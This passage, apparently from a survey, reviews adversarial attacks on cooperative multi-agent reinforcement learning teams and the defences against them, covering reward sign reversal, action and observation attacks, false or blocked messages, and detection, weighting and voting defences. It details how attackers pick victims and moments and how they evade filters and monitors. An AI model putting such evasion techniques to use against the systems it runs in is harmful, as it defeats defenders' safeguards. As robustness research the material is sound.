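The estimates can still mislead the attacker. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8, QMIX gives the same value to every outcome except the best. Forcing one agent to play A cuts the team's payoff from 8 to 1, while forcing both agents to play A cuts it only to 2, yet QMIX's estimates are the same for the two attacks. In StarCraft, Lee and colleagues found that value-minimising attacks often made units move back and forth, which they attribute to errors of this kind.

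An attacker can also try to lower the team's return without controlling actions directly. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a two-step attack on one team member. The attacker first uses reinforcement learning to learn which actions by that agent would most reduce the team's reward. It then alters the agent's observations so that the agent's own network chooses those actions. Small alterations cannot induce every action, so one version of the attack adds a term to the first step that favours actions the second step can induce.

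### EGA and ROMANCE

An attacker with a limited budget also has to choose which agents to attack and when. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces evolutionary generation of attackers (EGA), a method that trains attackers to make these choices, and ROMANCE, a defence built on it.

Each attacker may replace at most $K$ actions per episode. At every step, it sees the full state and its remaining budget, then selects one agent or none. A selected agent must play its lowest-scoring action. The attacker learns which agent to select by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the team's reward as its own reward. The team still receives its true reward.

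An attacker that spends its whole budget in the first few steps may have nothing left for the decisive ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore train each attacker to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-r_t - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(v(\cdot \mid s_t, k_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)\right)\right],$$

where $v$ is the attacker's rule for selecting a victim, $k_t$ is its remaining budget, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference rule that seldom attacks. The Kullback-Leibler term penalises the attacker for departing from this rule, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An attack is then worthwhile only if it does enough damage to outweigh the penalty.

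A team trained against one attacker might learn to beat only that attacker. EGA therefore trains several attackers at once and rewards them for making different selections in the same situations. It also keeps an archive of earlier attackers. In each round, it draws attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage, and trains them further. EGA adds a new attacker to the archive if it differs enough from the most similar one already there, and otherwise keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, EGA removes the oldest attacker.

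ROMANCE alternates between training the attackers against a fixed team and training the team against fixed attackers. When the attackers are fixed, the team's task is an ordinary Dec-POMDP whose transitions and rewards include the effects of the attacks, so QMIX can learn in it without modification. On the StarCraft map 2s3z with eight attacks per episode, ROMANCE teams won 81.6% of battles against new EGA attackers, compared with 26.7% for ordinary QMIX teams.

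The new attackers came from separate training runs but used the same method. EGA's attackers differ in which agents they target and when, but they always replace the victim's action with its lowest-scoring one. The result therefore shows that ROMANCE can handle new victims and new timing, but it does not show how ROMANCE would handle an attacker that forces a different action.

Some evidence suggests that ROMANCE training also teaches agents to handle a teammate's failure. In an example from Yuan and colleagues on the map MMM, an attack draws a Marauder away from its squad. Squads trained with ordinary QMIX continue the assault, while ROMANCE squads retreat and wait for the Marauder to rejoin them. When an attack stops the Medivac from healing, healthy ROMANCE units move forward to shield a dying Marine until it can get treatment. These selected examples do not show how often the behaviour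 occurs, but they suggest that training against a value-minimising attack can reduce a squad's dependence on any one member. The skills needed against value-minimising and interaction attacks may therefore partly overlap.

### Fleeing squads and chaotic ones

Besides testing trained squads with altered observations and a traitor, Guo and colleagues corrupted rewards during training. In each episode they reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards. Squads trained with QMIX or MAPPO then won no battles on 2s3z or on 11m, a map with eleven Marines a side.

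The corrupted squads mostly fled. Damage and kills bring the largest rewards, so the attack taught the squads to avoid fighting successfully, while dying was still penalised. On 11m, QMIX squads lost an average of only two Marines and killed no enemies before time ran out. MAPPO squads on the same map did not flee. They lost all eleven Marines in every battle and killed almost no enemies. As with the reversed reward in the two-door game, the attack determined what the squads learned to avoid but not how they avoided it.

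Squads with altered observations kept fighting, but Guo and colleagues describe their actions as chaotic and uncooperative. QMIX squads on 11m killed an average of 5.5 of the 11 enemies but lost every battle. Guo and colleagues explain that the attack only makes each agent's best action look worse, so the agent chooses another, which may still be useful. When a squad needs to concentrate its fire, agents can each choose a reasonable second-best action and still act poorly as a group.

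The traitor behaved differently again. It hid behind its squad, upset its teammates' decisions, and moved forward to die once the others were dead.

These behaviours don't reliably identify the attack that caused them. The descriptions come from replays, and the fleeing resulted from the particular rewards that Guo and colleagues reversed. A different false reward could have produced a well-organised squad with the wrong aim, as in the two-door game. Units may also retreat when nobody has tampered with their rewards, because Lee and colleagues' interaction-breaking attack selects retreat to reduce one group's influence on another.

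### What is altered and what is optimised

The following table separates what the attacker changes from what it is trying to achieve.

| What the attacker alters | Aim: lower return or value | Aim: less influence between agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | Sign reversal by Guo and colleagues | No example |
| **Observation** | Induced bad actions in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Interaction-breaking attack, by hiding teammates |
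| **Message** | Learned false messages; inverted messages in the two-door game | Random messages in the two-door game |
| **Action** | EGA; Wolfpack; the traitor | Interaction-breaking attack, by replacing actions |
| **Link** | Byzantine edge | Byzantine edge |

Interaction attacks include everything in the message and link rows, everything in the right-hand column, and any observation attack that falsifies an agent's view of its teammates. A learned false message can therefore be both an interaction attack and a value-minimising one. The Byzantine edge appears twice because its messages may change arbitrarily, so a defence must withstand either aim.

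Some attacks fit these categories less neatly. Wu and colleagues' attacker aims for a particular policy, which may or may not harm the team, and makes the agents' best choices independent of one another only to achieve it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that minimises the estimated team value but chooses its later victims by how strongly they respond to the first attack. The Wolfpack attack uses the interaction structure to find targets without aiming to reduce influence, so training against value-minimising attacks could already expose a team to some failures of interaction.

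### Timing, access, persistence and detection

Value-minimising and interaction attacks usually target trained agents, whereas reward corruption happens during training. But a defender can also use such attacks during training, as ROMANCE does, and corrupted links can mislead agents that exchange information while they learn.

The attacks also require different kinds of access. Guo and colleagues' sign reversal requires control of the reward signal but no knowledge of the agents' networks, and Wu and colleagues' attacker needs the dataset but not the learning algorithm. A lowest-value attack requires control of an agent's actions and access to its value network. Lee and colleagues' interaction-breaking attack can work without value estimates, but it needs data on the whole team's histories and actions to estimate influence. An attacker on a communication channel may need access only to the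 messages. Liu and Lai use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the environment, not the victims' networks, so comparisons between papers require care.

The effects of reward corruption last longest. Once training stops, the false aim remains in the policy until someone retrains it, even if the attacker is gone. Agents that continue to learn from true rewards may recover. An attack on trained agents ends when the interference ends, but the damage to that episode may be permanent. For example, a Medivac cannot help if it regains control after its squad has died.

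Ordinary training records may not reveal corrupted rewards, because the agents appear to improve and their value estimates match the rewards they receive. The most reliable check is an independent measure of success. In StarCraft, a developer can recalculate rewards from recorded damage and kills, or count victories. Checking is much harder when the reward comes from human ratings or other feedback with no second source.

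A simple monitor could detect an action attack that always selects the lowest-scoring action. A trained agent that follows its value network normally plays its highest-scoring action, so a monitor with access to the agent's history and network could flag any step on which it plays its lowest. This monitor would miss an attacker who picks actions for their effect on influence, since a retreat may score poorly without scoring worst. A more general monitor could compare the action an agent chose with the one it carried out, and would catch both attacks. Neither monitor would detect a hidden teammate or a false message, because the deceived agent still picks its own highest-scoring action and carries it out. To detect those attacks, the team needs a second source of information about what the agent should have seen or heard.

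## Altering or silencing messages between trained agents

Trained agents respond to messages as they learned to, whether or not the messages are genuine. The harm an attacker on the channel can do depends on whether it can change messages, add new ones or only block them, and on how many agents it can reach.

### Altering, inventing and blocking

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on trained agents, distinguishes two ways to deliver a false message. In communication perturbation, the attacker intercepts an honest agent's message and alters it. In malicious communication, the attacker sends false messages through an agent it controls, and the honest messages arrive intact. An attacker can also block a message, which removes information without adding anything false.

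These powers differ in how much harm they allow. In the two-door game, an attacker who can alter agent 1's message can invert it and make the team lose every game. An attacker who can only block the message cannot push the win rate below 50%, because any guess agent 2 makes is then right half the time. If the attacker adds a second, contradictory message, the result depends on how agent 2 handles a conflict that did not occur in training.

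Blocking a message is also easier to notice than altering one, provided the receiver can tell that no message arrived. If the software fills the gap with zeros, as SMAC does for allies out of range, the receiver may mistake a blocked message for a real one.

Attacks also differ in how many agents they mislead. A broadcast attack falsifies a message for all its recipients, misleading them in the same way. A single-victim attack changes only what one agent receives, so that agent has different information from its teammates. This can be worse when safety depends on agreement. For example, cars at a junction will all wait if they all receive a false message that the road ahead is blocked, but if only one receives a false message that the road is clear, it may drive into the others.

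Researchers also limit the attacker in different ways. *SoK* and other papers often study small changes to messages, which are hard to detect. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) instead lets the attacker change some of the messages by any amount, on the grounds that changing most of them would probably expose the attacker. The victim does not know which messages are false.

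### Early attacks

The first attacks on learned communication appeared in 2020 and 2021. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put one self-interested agent into a team that had learned to explore a grid together. The agent learned to send misleading messages, and its teammates' average return fell from 67.1 to 45.6. When it could not send messages, their return was 58.6. After the team retrained alongside it, their return recovered to 60.8. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied vehicles that pool what they see to detect objects, without reinforcement learning. Small changes to one vehicle's messages cut detection accuracy from 82% to 8% with two vehicles, but only from 93% to 76% with six, because the honest messages diluted the false one. Xue, Qiu and colleagues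 (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, used reinforcement learning to train a compromised agent to send harmful messages. Returns fell by 40% and 33% in two versions of Predator-Prey, where random noise had done little. In the easy version of Traffic Junction, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%.

### Choosing a message, a victim and a moment

These attackers did not work out which messages were most worth changing. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) addresses this problem for an attacker who can alter some of the messages that one agent receives at each step, and can switch victims between steps. The attacker has to decide which agent to mislead, when to do it, which messages to alter and how. The attack is white-box, and each victim takes the action $a$ with the highest estimated value, $Q(a)$.

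The attacker needs a loss function, a formula that scores how promising a change is. All three of the loss functions in the paper start by turning the victim's values into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}.$$

Let $a^\star$ be the action the victim would take without interference, $a^-$ the one it values least, and $g(a) = Q(a^\star) - Q(a)$ the gap between the best action and action $a$. The attacker tries to make one of the following as large as possible:

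$$L_u = -\log p(a^\star), \qquad L_m = \log p(a^-), \qquad L_w = \frac{\sum_a g(a)\log p(a)}{\sum_a g(a)}.$$

The untargeted loss, $L_u$, is the usual choice in earlier work. It rewards the attacker for making the original action less likely, whatever replaces it. The maximum loss, $L_m$, rewards making the worst action more likely. The weighted loss, $L_w$, is a compromise that favours each action in proportion to its gap. (The paper's printed formula for $L_m$ has the largest gap in place of the worst action's value, which would not favour the worst action. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

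Suppose a predator values moving north at 10, east at 9 and south at 4. The untargeted attack succeeds if the predator goes east, though the team then loses only 1 point by the predator's own estimate. The maximum loss pushes the predator toward south, which would lose the team 6 points but is harder to bring about. The weighted loss gives east a weight of 1/7 and south 6/7.

To find the weakest link, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would change if each number in a message changed slightly. For the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, it adds up the sizes of these effects:

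$$P(i,j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|,$$

where $m_{ij,k}$ is the $k$-th number in the message. The attacker then makes its choices in order:

1. For each agent, it ranks the incoming messages by $P$ and keeps the top few.
2. It picks as its victim the agent whose top messages have the largest total.
3. It attacks only if that total exceeds a threshold, which controls how often it intervenes.
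4. It alters the chosen messages in 20 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, without moving any message more than a distance of 1 from the original.

$P(i,j)$ also measures interaction structure, since it shows how strongly one agent's message can affect another's decision at that moment. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction, and it can be large even when the sender is perfectly predictable. But it describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it could be small even when replacing the whole message would matter a great deal.

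### Changing an action without doing harm

Standen and colleagues tested the attack on a navigation task, two versions of Predator-Prey, and two of Traffic Junction. The baseline attacks used the untargeted loss, altered randomly chosen messages, and chose the victim and when to attack using simpler formulas based on the victim's action values.

The clearest results come from the large, four-junction version of Traffic Junction, where each car sends its full observation to the others. The team loses 10 points for each collision and 0.01 points for each unit of time its cars spend on the road. The table shows results with about half the steps under attack.

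| How the attacker chooses the car and the moment | Attacked steps on which the car's action changed | Collisions per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Gradient of the maximum loss | 99% | 18.03 | −218.4 |
| Gradient of the weighted loss | 99% | 17.29 | −210.6 |
| Largest gap between the car's two values | 96% | 15.23 | −188.7 |
| Highest single value | 100% | 2.83 | −58.0 |
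| Ratio of the higher value to the lower | 100% | 0.16 | −29.4 |

The attack in the last row changed the victim's action every time, but the team lost about one point. The maximum-loss attack changed actions slightly less often, and the team lost 190 points, about 179 of them through collisions.

The difference comes from how much the changed decisions affect the team's score. The team loses a fraction of a point if a car stops briefly on an empty road, but 10 points if a car that should have stopped drives into an occupied square. An attacker can therefore have a perfect success rate by changing only decisions that hardly matter, and these may be the easiest to change because the car had little reason to prefer either option.

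The ratio method probably does this. It divides the higher value by one plus the lower value, and in Traffic Junction every reward is negative. If a car values its options at −2 and −2.1, the ratio is about 1.8. If it values them at −2 and −12, because one of them leads to a crash, the ratio is about 0.18. For values in this range, the method favors the car whose choice matters less.

The choice of loss matters for a similar reason. Cars have only two actions, stop and go, so making the best action less likely is the same as making the worst one more likely. All the losses therefore push a given message in the same direction. They differ in which car and which moment they select. If $g$ is the gap between a car's two values and $p$ the probability of its better action, the gradients have sizes

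$$|\nabla L_u| = (1-p)\,|\nabla g|, \qquad |\nabla L_m| = p\,|\nabla g|.$$

The value of $1-p$ is about 0.00005 when a wrong move would lose 10 points, and about 0.47 when it would lose 0.1 points. If a message could shift the gap equally in both cases, the trivial decision would look about 10,000 times as promising as the dangerous one under the untargeted loss, while the dangerous one would look nearly twice as promising under the maximum loss.

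The paper's comparison fits this explanation. When Standen and colleagues kept their gradient method but used the untargeted loss, reward at the same attack rate fell only to about −31. With the maximum loss, it fell to −218.4 when the attacker ranked the messages and to −227.7 when it picked them at random. Ranking the messages therefore did not help in this task, and the damage came from choosing the right car at the right time.

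Ranking helped more in the version of Predator-Prey with diagonal moves. When the attacker targeted three-quarters of the steps, the weighted loss cut the reward from 35.6 to 17.1 with ranked messages and to 20.8 with random ones. The predators have many actions in this version, so the choice of loss also affects where the attacker tries to send them.

In Traffic Junction, the maximum and weighted losses are identical because there are only two actions, so the gaps of 8 to 18 points between their results must come from chance or implementation details. Gaps of this size also make the gradient method's 30-point lead over the simple value-gap method look less decisive. With three-quarters of the steps under attack, the value-gap method was clearly stronger, with a reward of −261.1 and 22 collisions. The maximum-loss attack did less damage at that rate than with half the steps under attack,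 and the reward rose to −177.6.

Standen and colleagues found that the gradient attacks had the greatest effect in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, beating the baselines by 42% on average in those cases. An attacker who wants to do serious harm should evidently consider the stakes, but no single way of measuring them is best.

### Attacks that fail or help the team

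The same attacks had much less effect on teams that used RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), a method in which agents learn what to send by trial and error. In the large Traffic Junction, RIAL teams earned a reward of −25.8 without an attack and −24.9 when the maximum-loss attack was applied to half the steps. The most damaging attack across all attack rates lowered the reward to −32.8, with 0.67 collisions per episode. In the diagonal Predator-Prey, the maximum-loss attack lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7 but did not reduce the number of prey caught, so it mainly delayed the team or wasted its attempts. The main exception was Navigation, where frequent attacks cut the reward from 0.68 to about zero.

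Part of the reason may be the attacker's budget. A RIAL agent in these tests chooses from four messages, each a pair of numbers equal to 1 or −1. Neighbouring messages are therefore 2 apart, so an attacker who can move a message by only 1 gets at most halfway to the next one, which can make the message ambiguous but can't turn it into a different one. An attacker who could replace messages might do far more harm, so these results don't show that RIAL is safe in general.

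RIAL cars may also depend less on the messages they receive. Lowe and colleagues found that agents in simple games can send informative messages that other agents don't act on. The experiments don't include RIAL teams with their messages removed, which would show how much the teams' performance depends on those messages.

Some attacks raised the team's reward. In navigation with shared observations, the team earned 1.56 without interference, and five of the eight attacks raised this to between 1.97 and 2.04 when they changed messages in about a quarter of the steps. With RIAL, one attack raised the reward from 0.68 to 1.38. If the agents' values were accurate, forcing an agent away from its best action could not improve the expected result. Standen and colleagues conclude that the teams were not as well trained as their method assumes, and had settled into behavior that an occasional disruption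 could improve.

The attack uses value estimates to decide how to change messages, so errors in those estimates can lead to poor choices, as they do in other value-minimising attacks. It also leaves open what would happen if an attacker chose messages for their effect on coordination instead of value.

### Silencing the channels a team uses most

An attacker who blocks messages needs to find a channel that the team cannot do without, but does not have to invent a convincing false message. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, argue that many teams have such channels, because agents that learn whom to talk to often end up using a few channels heavily. They examined two methods, T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn when to communicate with each teammate. They report that 30% of the channels carried nearly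 70% of the communication with T2MAC.

That figure is hard to reconcile with their other measurements. On their StarCraft map, T2MAC channels had an average frequency of 28.6 and a maximum of 47.3. Even if the top 30% of channels had all reached that maximum, they would have carried only about half of the communication. The same calculation for Predator-Prey gives at most 55%. Communication was uneven, since the quietest StarCraft channel had a frequency of only 8.2, but it was probably less concentrated than the headline figure suggests.

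How often agents communicate is also an imperfect guide to which channels matter most. Two agents may exchange routine messages all the time, while another pair sends messages only when a collision is imminent. Ma and colleagues' method, DMAC, therefore trains an adversary to find critical channels by how much damage silencing them does.

The adversary has one decision-maker for each pair of agents, which makes 36 for a team of nine. At every step, each decision-maker sees what its two agents observe, along with information about their neighbours in which nearby agents count for more. It then either leaves the channel open or masks it, which blocks messages in both directions. The agents' own policies stay fixed while the adversary learns. Its reward is

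$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{\sum_t \gamma^t \left(w_1 r_t + w_2 m_t\right) + \xi},$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward, $m_t$ is the number of masked channels, $w_1$ and $w_2$ set their relative importance, and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The adversary earns more when the team earns less, but also when it masks fewer channels. Without the second term, it could simply silence everyone and learn nothing about which channels matter. The formula works as intended only while the sum in the denominator stays positive, so tasks with negative rewards, such as Traffic Junction, would need an adjustment.

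The adversary combines its individual value estimates as QMIX does, so each decision-maker can choose separately whether to mask its channel. DMAC then retrains the team's communication policy while the adversary masks channels, so agents that relied on one teammate have to find other sources of information.

Ma and colleagues tested DMAC with nine agents in StarCraft, seven in a navigation task, ten in Traffic Junction and eight in Predator-Prey. The table shows how often T2MAC teams completed each task before and after DMAC training.

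| Task | No attack | Learned false messages | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 81.2% → 83.7% | 27.8% → 60.4% | 32.1% → 69.9% |
| Navigation | 87.4% → 89.5% | 30.1% → 62.7% | 37.7% → 70.1% |
| Traffic Junction | 91.7% → 93.8% | 45.8% → 70.4% | 43.6% → 73.8% |
| Predator-Prey | 88.6% → 90.7% | 37.9% → 66.3% | 39.1% → 74.4% |

In StarCraft, false messages from a learned attack lowered the win rate of an ordinary T2MAC team by 53 percentage points and that of a DMAC-trained team by 23. DMAC improved I2C teams by similar amounts. It also did better than two existing defences. Under the learned attack in StarCraft, a message filter raised T2MAC's win rate to 33.2%, and a method that combines decisions based on random subsets of messages raised it to 37.6%.

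Communication also became more even. In StarCraft, T2MAC's busiest channel fell from 47.3 to 42.5 and its quietest rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while the average barely changed, so the agents spread their messages over more channels without sending more. In Predator-Prey, the average rose slightly, from 23.9 to 26.1.

DMAC's adversary silences channels during training, but the attacks in the table send false messages, so these tests do not quite measure what DMAC trains for. Training against silence could plausibly help against false messages too, since an agent that can manage without any particular teammate's messages should be harder to mislead through that teammate, just as additional honest vehicles weakened the attack in Tu and colleagues' experiments. But a silent channel only leaves an agent without information, while a false message may give it a reason to do the wrong thing, so a team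 could handle silence well and still be misled by false messages.

The learned attack may also be far from the worst case. In Traffic Junction, it did slightly less damage to the ordinary T2MAC team than random messages did, and elsewhere it did only a little more. An attacker that learns to minimise the team's reward should do more damage than random messages, so a stronger one might reduce DMAC's advantage. The main results also don't show whether masking the most critical channels works better than masking channels at random, which would take much less computation and could also teach a team not to rely on any single channel.

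## Defences against false messages

DMAC trains a team to cope with silent channels, but this does not prepare an agent to handle messages that arrive and may be false. Three methods from 2021 to 2023 introduced the main ways to handle suspicious messages, which are to repair them, give them less weight or outvote them. An agent usually cannot check directly whether a message is true, so each method relies on other evidence, such as examples of the attack, the agent's own observations or agreement among its teammates. An attacker who can get around that evidence can defeat the defence.

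### Detecting and repairing

Xue and colleagues placed a filter between senders and receivers. One network, the detector, estimates the probability that a message is malicious, and the filter flags messages at random according to these probabilities. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with its estimate of the original.

The filter trains against a fixed attacker in simulation, where the original messages are available. In simplified form, it maximises

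$$J = J_{\text{return}} + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log h(y \mid m)\right] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m^\star - g(m)\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the message as sent, $m^\star$ the original, $y$ the correct label (malicious or honest), $h$ the detector and $g$ the reconstructor. The first term rewards the detector for choices that raise the team's return under attack, the second rewards correct labels, and the third penalises poor reconstructions. The reconstructor is also trained on honest messages, which it should return unchanged, so that false alarms do little harm.

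In the easy version of Traffic Junction, the filter raised the attacked team's success rate from 87.2% to 96.4%. In the hard version, the attack cut the rate from 94.9% to 88.8% and the filter raised it to 93.2%, but training runs varied so much that this recovery is uncertain. In Predator-Prey, the filter restored the team's return nearly to its original level.

The filter examines each message by itself, without the receiver's observations, so it can reconstruct the original only if the false version retains traces of it. Xue and colleagues' attacker leaves such traces because it adds a disturbance to the original message or blends the two, and its training penalises large changes. An attacker who replaced the whole message with a plausible one would leave nothing to reconstruct. In the two-door game, for example, a filter that sees only one bit cannot distinguish an honest "left" from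 an inverted "right".

An attacker can also learn to evade the filter. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and kept training the attacker, it regained more than half of its effect. Returns in the two versions of Predator-Prey fell by about 30% and 20%, compared with 40% and 33% without a filter.

They responded by treating attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, they trained a new attacker against the current mix of filters and a new filter against the current mix of attackers. They added both to growing collections, tested every attacker against every filter, and calculated new mixes from which neither side could gain by switching to another policy in its collection. The resulting mix of filters had a modest advantage over a single filter, with expected returns 2% to 11% higher. All the attackers had the same design.

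The filter did less well in a later comparison by Ma and colleagues. Under a learned attack on T2MAC teams, it raised success rates by only 0.3 to 9.7 percentage points across four tasks. Without an attack, it lowered success rates in all four, by at most 2.5 points. Ma and colleagues attribute such a loss in StarCraft to the filter altering correct messages.

### Weighing each message

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, avoid a strict choice between trusting a message and rejecting it. In their method, ADMAC, the receiver estimates how reliable each message is and scales its influence accordingly. Most networks mix all incoming messages together, which makes it hard to turn one down. ADMAC keeps their contributions separate:

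$$v_i = f_B(h_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_i(m_j)\, f_M(o_i, m_j), \qquad p_i(a) = \frac{e^{v_i(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v_i(b)}}.$$

The function $f_B$ scores every action using agent $i$'s memory $h_i$, which includes its latest observation. For each message $m_j$, the function $f_M$ scores the actions again, and a weight $w_i(m_j)$ between 0 and 1 sets how much those scores count. The last step turns the total scores into probabilities.

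Suppose a car's own information gives waiting a score of 1 and going a score of 0, so it goes with probability 27%. A false message adds 4 to the score for going. This raises the probability of going to 95% if the message has full weight, but only to 35% if it has a weight of 0.1.

Yu and colleagues prove that a message always raises the probability of the action it favours most and lowers that of the action it favours least, and that a larger weight strengthens both effects. But the weight scales a message's influence without capping it. A message that added 40 to the score for going would have the same effect at a weight of 0.1 as the original at full weight. An attacker can therefore look for messages that produce extreme scores as well as messages that seem reliable.

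Keeping the contributions separate also limits what agents can express. If one message named a door and another read "same" or "opposite", no sum of separate scores could always pick the right door, because the meaning of each message depends on the other. In the tasks Yu and colleagues tested, however, unattacked teams performed no worse with this structure.

In the reliability estimator's training data, a message is labelled reliable if it scores the action that the agent would most likely take without interference above the average for all actions. Because the label measures whether a message is helpful, an altered message can still count as reliable. Unlike Xue and colleagues' filter, the estimator also sees the receiver's observations and memory, so it can detect when a message places a target where the receiver has already searched and found nothing.

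Yu and colleagues tested teams of five on collecting food, catching prey and hunting treasure, and measured how long each team took to finish. They used four attacks that had not been part of the estimator's training:

- adding random noise to a message;
- generating ten random messages and sending the most disruptive one;
- changing a message in one large step along the gradient;
- changing it in five smaller steps.

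ADMAC had the best overall results of the four methods Yu and colleagues compared. Ordinary adversarial training helped against the stronger attacks but made unattacked teams slightly slower. Teams did better when the researchers replaced ADMAC's estimator with an ideal one that labelled every message correctly, so misjudged messages accounted for some of the remaining damage.

These attacks may not have been the most harmful possible. The last three were designed only to make the agent's best action less likely, so they could succeed by pushing the agent into a second choice that was almost as good. The attacks also targeted messages at random, and none learned over many episodes how to make the estimator treat false messages as reliable. The adaptive attacker that got past Xue and colleagues' filter would be a harder test.

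### Deciding from many small subsets

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds however the attacker produces its messages. In a team of $N$, each agent receives $N-1$ messages and learns during training to act on $k$ of them, chosen at random. After training, it works out an action for every possible subset of $k$ messages. It then takes the most common of these actions if it has a fixed list to choose from, or the median if its action is a number, such as a speed.

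Suppose that $C$ of the messages are false. A subset is clean if it contains none of them. For numerical actions, the theorem requires clean subsets to be in the majority:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

If this condition holds, the agent's action lies between the lowest and highest values that honest messages would have produced. When an action has several numbers, these bounds apply to each number separately. The condition can be met only if fewer than half of the messages are false, in which case $k = 1$ always meets it.

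In a team of ten, each agent receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, 21 pairs contain no false message and 15 contain at least one, so the condition holds. If three are false, only 15 pairs contain no false message, and the condition fails.

The theorem holds however much an attacker changes a message, because a false message belongs to the same number of subsets regardless of its content. Suppose the 21 clean pairs recommend driving at 40 to 50 mph and the 15 contaminated pairs recommend 1,000 mph. The average would be over 400 mph, but the median would be at most 50 mph, and raising the false value to a million would not change it.

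When agents choose from a fixed list of actions, the winning action must receive more votes than there are contaminated subsets, which ensures that at least one clean subset voted for it. With two false messages and subsets of two, 15 of the 36 subsets are contaminated, so the winning action needs at least 16 votes. No action may reach that threshold if the clean subsets disagree. For example, if their 21 votes split evenly among three actions, each gets seven, and the attacker's 15 votes can win.

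Smaller subsets tolerate more false messages, but each answer is then based on less information. Sun and colleagues tested the method on ten distributors who split about 300 customers among themselves at each step and tell one another what their customers wanted. The table applies the condition to this team. The last column gives the number of customers each answer is based on, including the distributor's own 30 or so.

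| Messages per subset | Number of subsets | False messages tolerated | Customers behind each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 | 90 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 | 120 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 | 150 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 | 180 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 300 |

Combining the answers recovers some of the lost precision, but each answer still draws only on its own subset of messages. Sun and colleagues suggest using the largest subsets that still tolerate the expected number of false messages. With subsets of two messages, their distributor agents and a team of nine food-collecting agents earned nearly as much reward with one or two false messages as with none. Even with three false messages, more than the guarantee covers, they did better than undefended teams and teams with adversarial training.

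The theorem guarantees that the action lies within the honest range, but an action in that range can still be bad. Suppose a vehicle has to steer around an obstacle, and 11 clean pairs recommend left while 10 recommend right. If the 15 contaminated pairs recommend straight on, the median is straight on, and the vehicle hits the obstacle even though the theorem's condition holds.

Sun and colleagues also bound how much value the agent can lose. With a fixed list of actions, if the voting condition holds at every step, the attacked agent's return is at least the lowest that the agent could have earned from randomly chosen honest subsets. For numerical actions, the bound is

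$$V_{\text{attacked}} \geq V_{\text{clean}} - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are the largest differences in immediate reward and in next-state probabilities between two actions in the honest range, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound becomes useless once $\epsilon_P$ reaches about 0.02, because it then allows the worst possible value. If two actions always lead to different states, however similar, $\epsilon_P$ is 2. The bound therefore says little about tasks in which slightly different movements reliably lead to slightly different positions.

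The number of subsets can also become impractically large. An agent in a team of ten needs only 36 answers per decision when it uses pairs, but an agent in a team of 30 that uses subsets of five needs 118,755. The agent can instead sample some of the subsets, but then the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. If that probability is 99% at each step, the guarantee has only about a 13% chance of holding throughout a 200-step episode.

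In Ma and colleagues' comparison, this method raised the success rates of attacked T2MAC teams by 2.6 to 12.3 percentage points, more than the filter did but far short of a full recovery. One possible reason for the shortfall is that T2MAC agents choose whom to communicate with, so they may receive too few messages for a useful vote. An agent needs at least three messages to tolerate a single false one.

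### When only one agent knows

Voting works best when several teammates know the same thing, and is much less suitable when only one agent knows it. Sun and colleagues' tests suit voting well because all the distributors' customers follow the same pattern of demand and several food collectors may find the same food.

Each message appears in a fraction $k/(N-1)$ of the subsets of size $k$. The method tolerates one false message only if more than half of the subsets exclude it. In that case, more than half of the subsets also exclude each honest message, including any warning.

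Suppose ten cars share information and only one can see a truck approaching the junction. If another car considers the nine messages it receives in pairs, the warning appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. If the other 28 favour going, the car drives into the truck's path even without an attack. If two of the remaining messages are also false, the guarantee can still hold, because pairs without false messages recommend going too. Training on random pairs might teach cars to slow down in case they are missing a warning, but they would then also slow down at clear junctions. Yu and colleagues found that this method made teams slower at their tasks when they were not under attack. They attribute this to its reliance on consensus, which keeps agents from using information that only one teammate has.

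ADMAC does not require teammates to agree, but it has trouble with unique facts because the receiver has nothing to compare a message with if it has never seen the place the message describes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to carry unique information.

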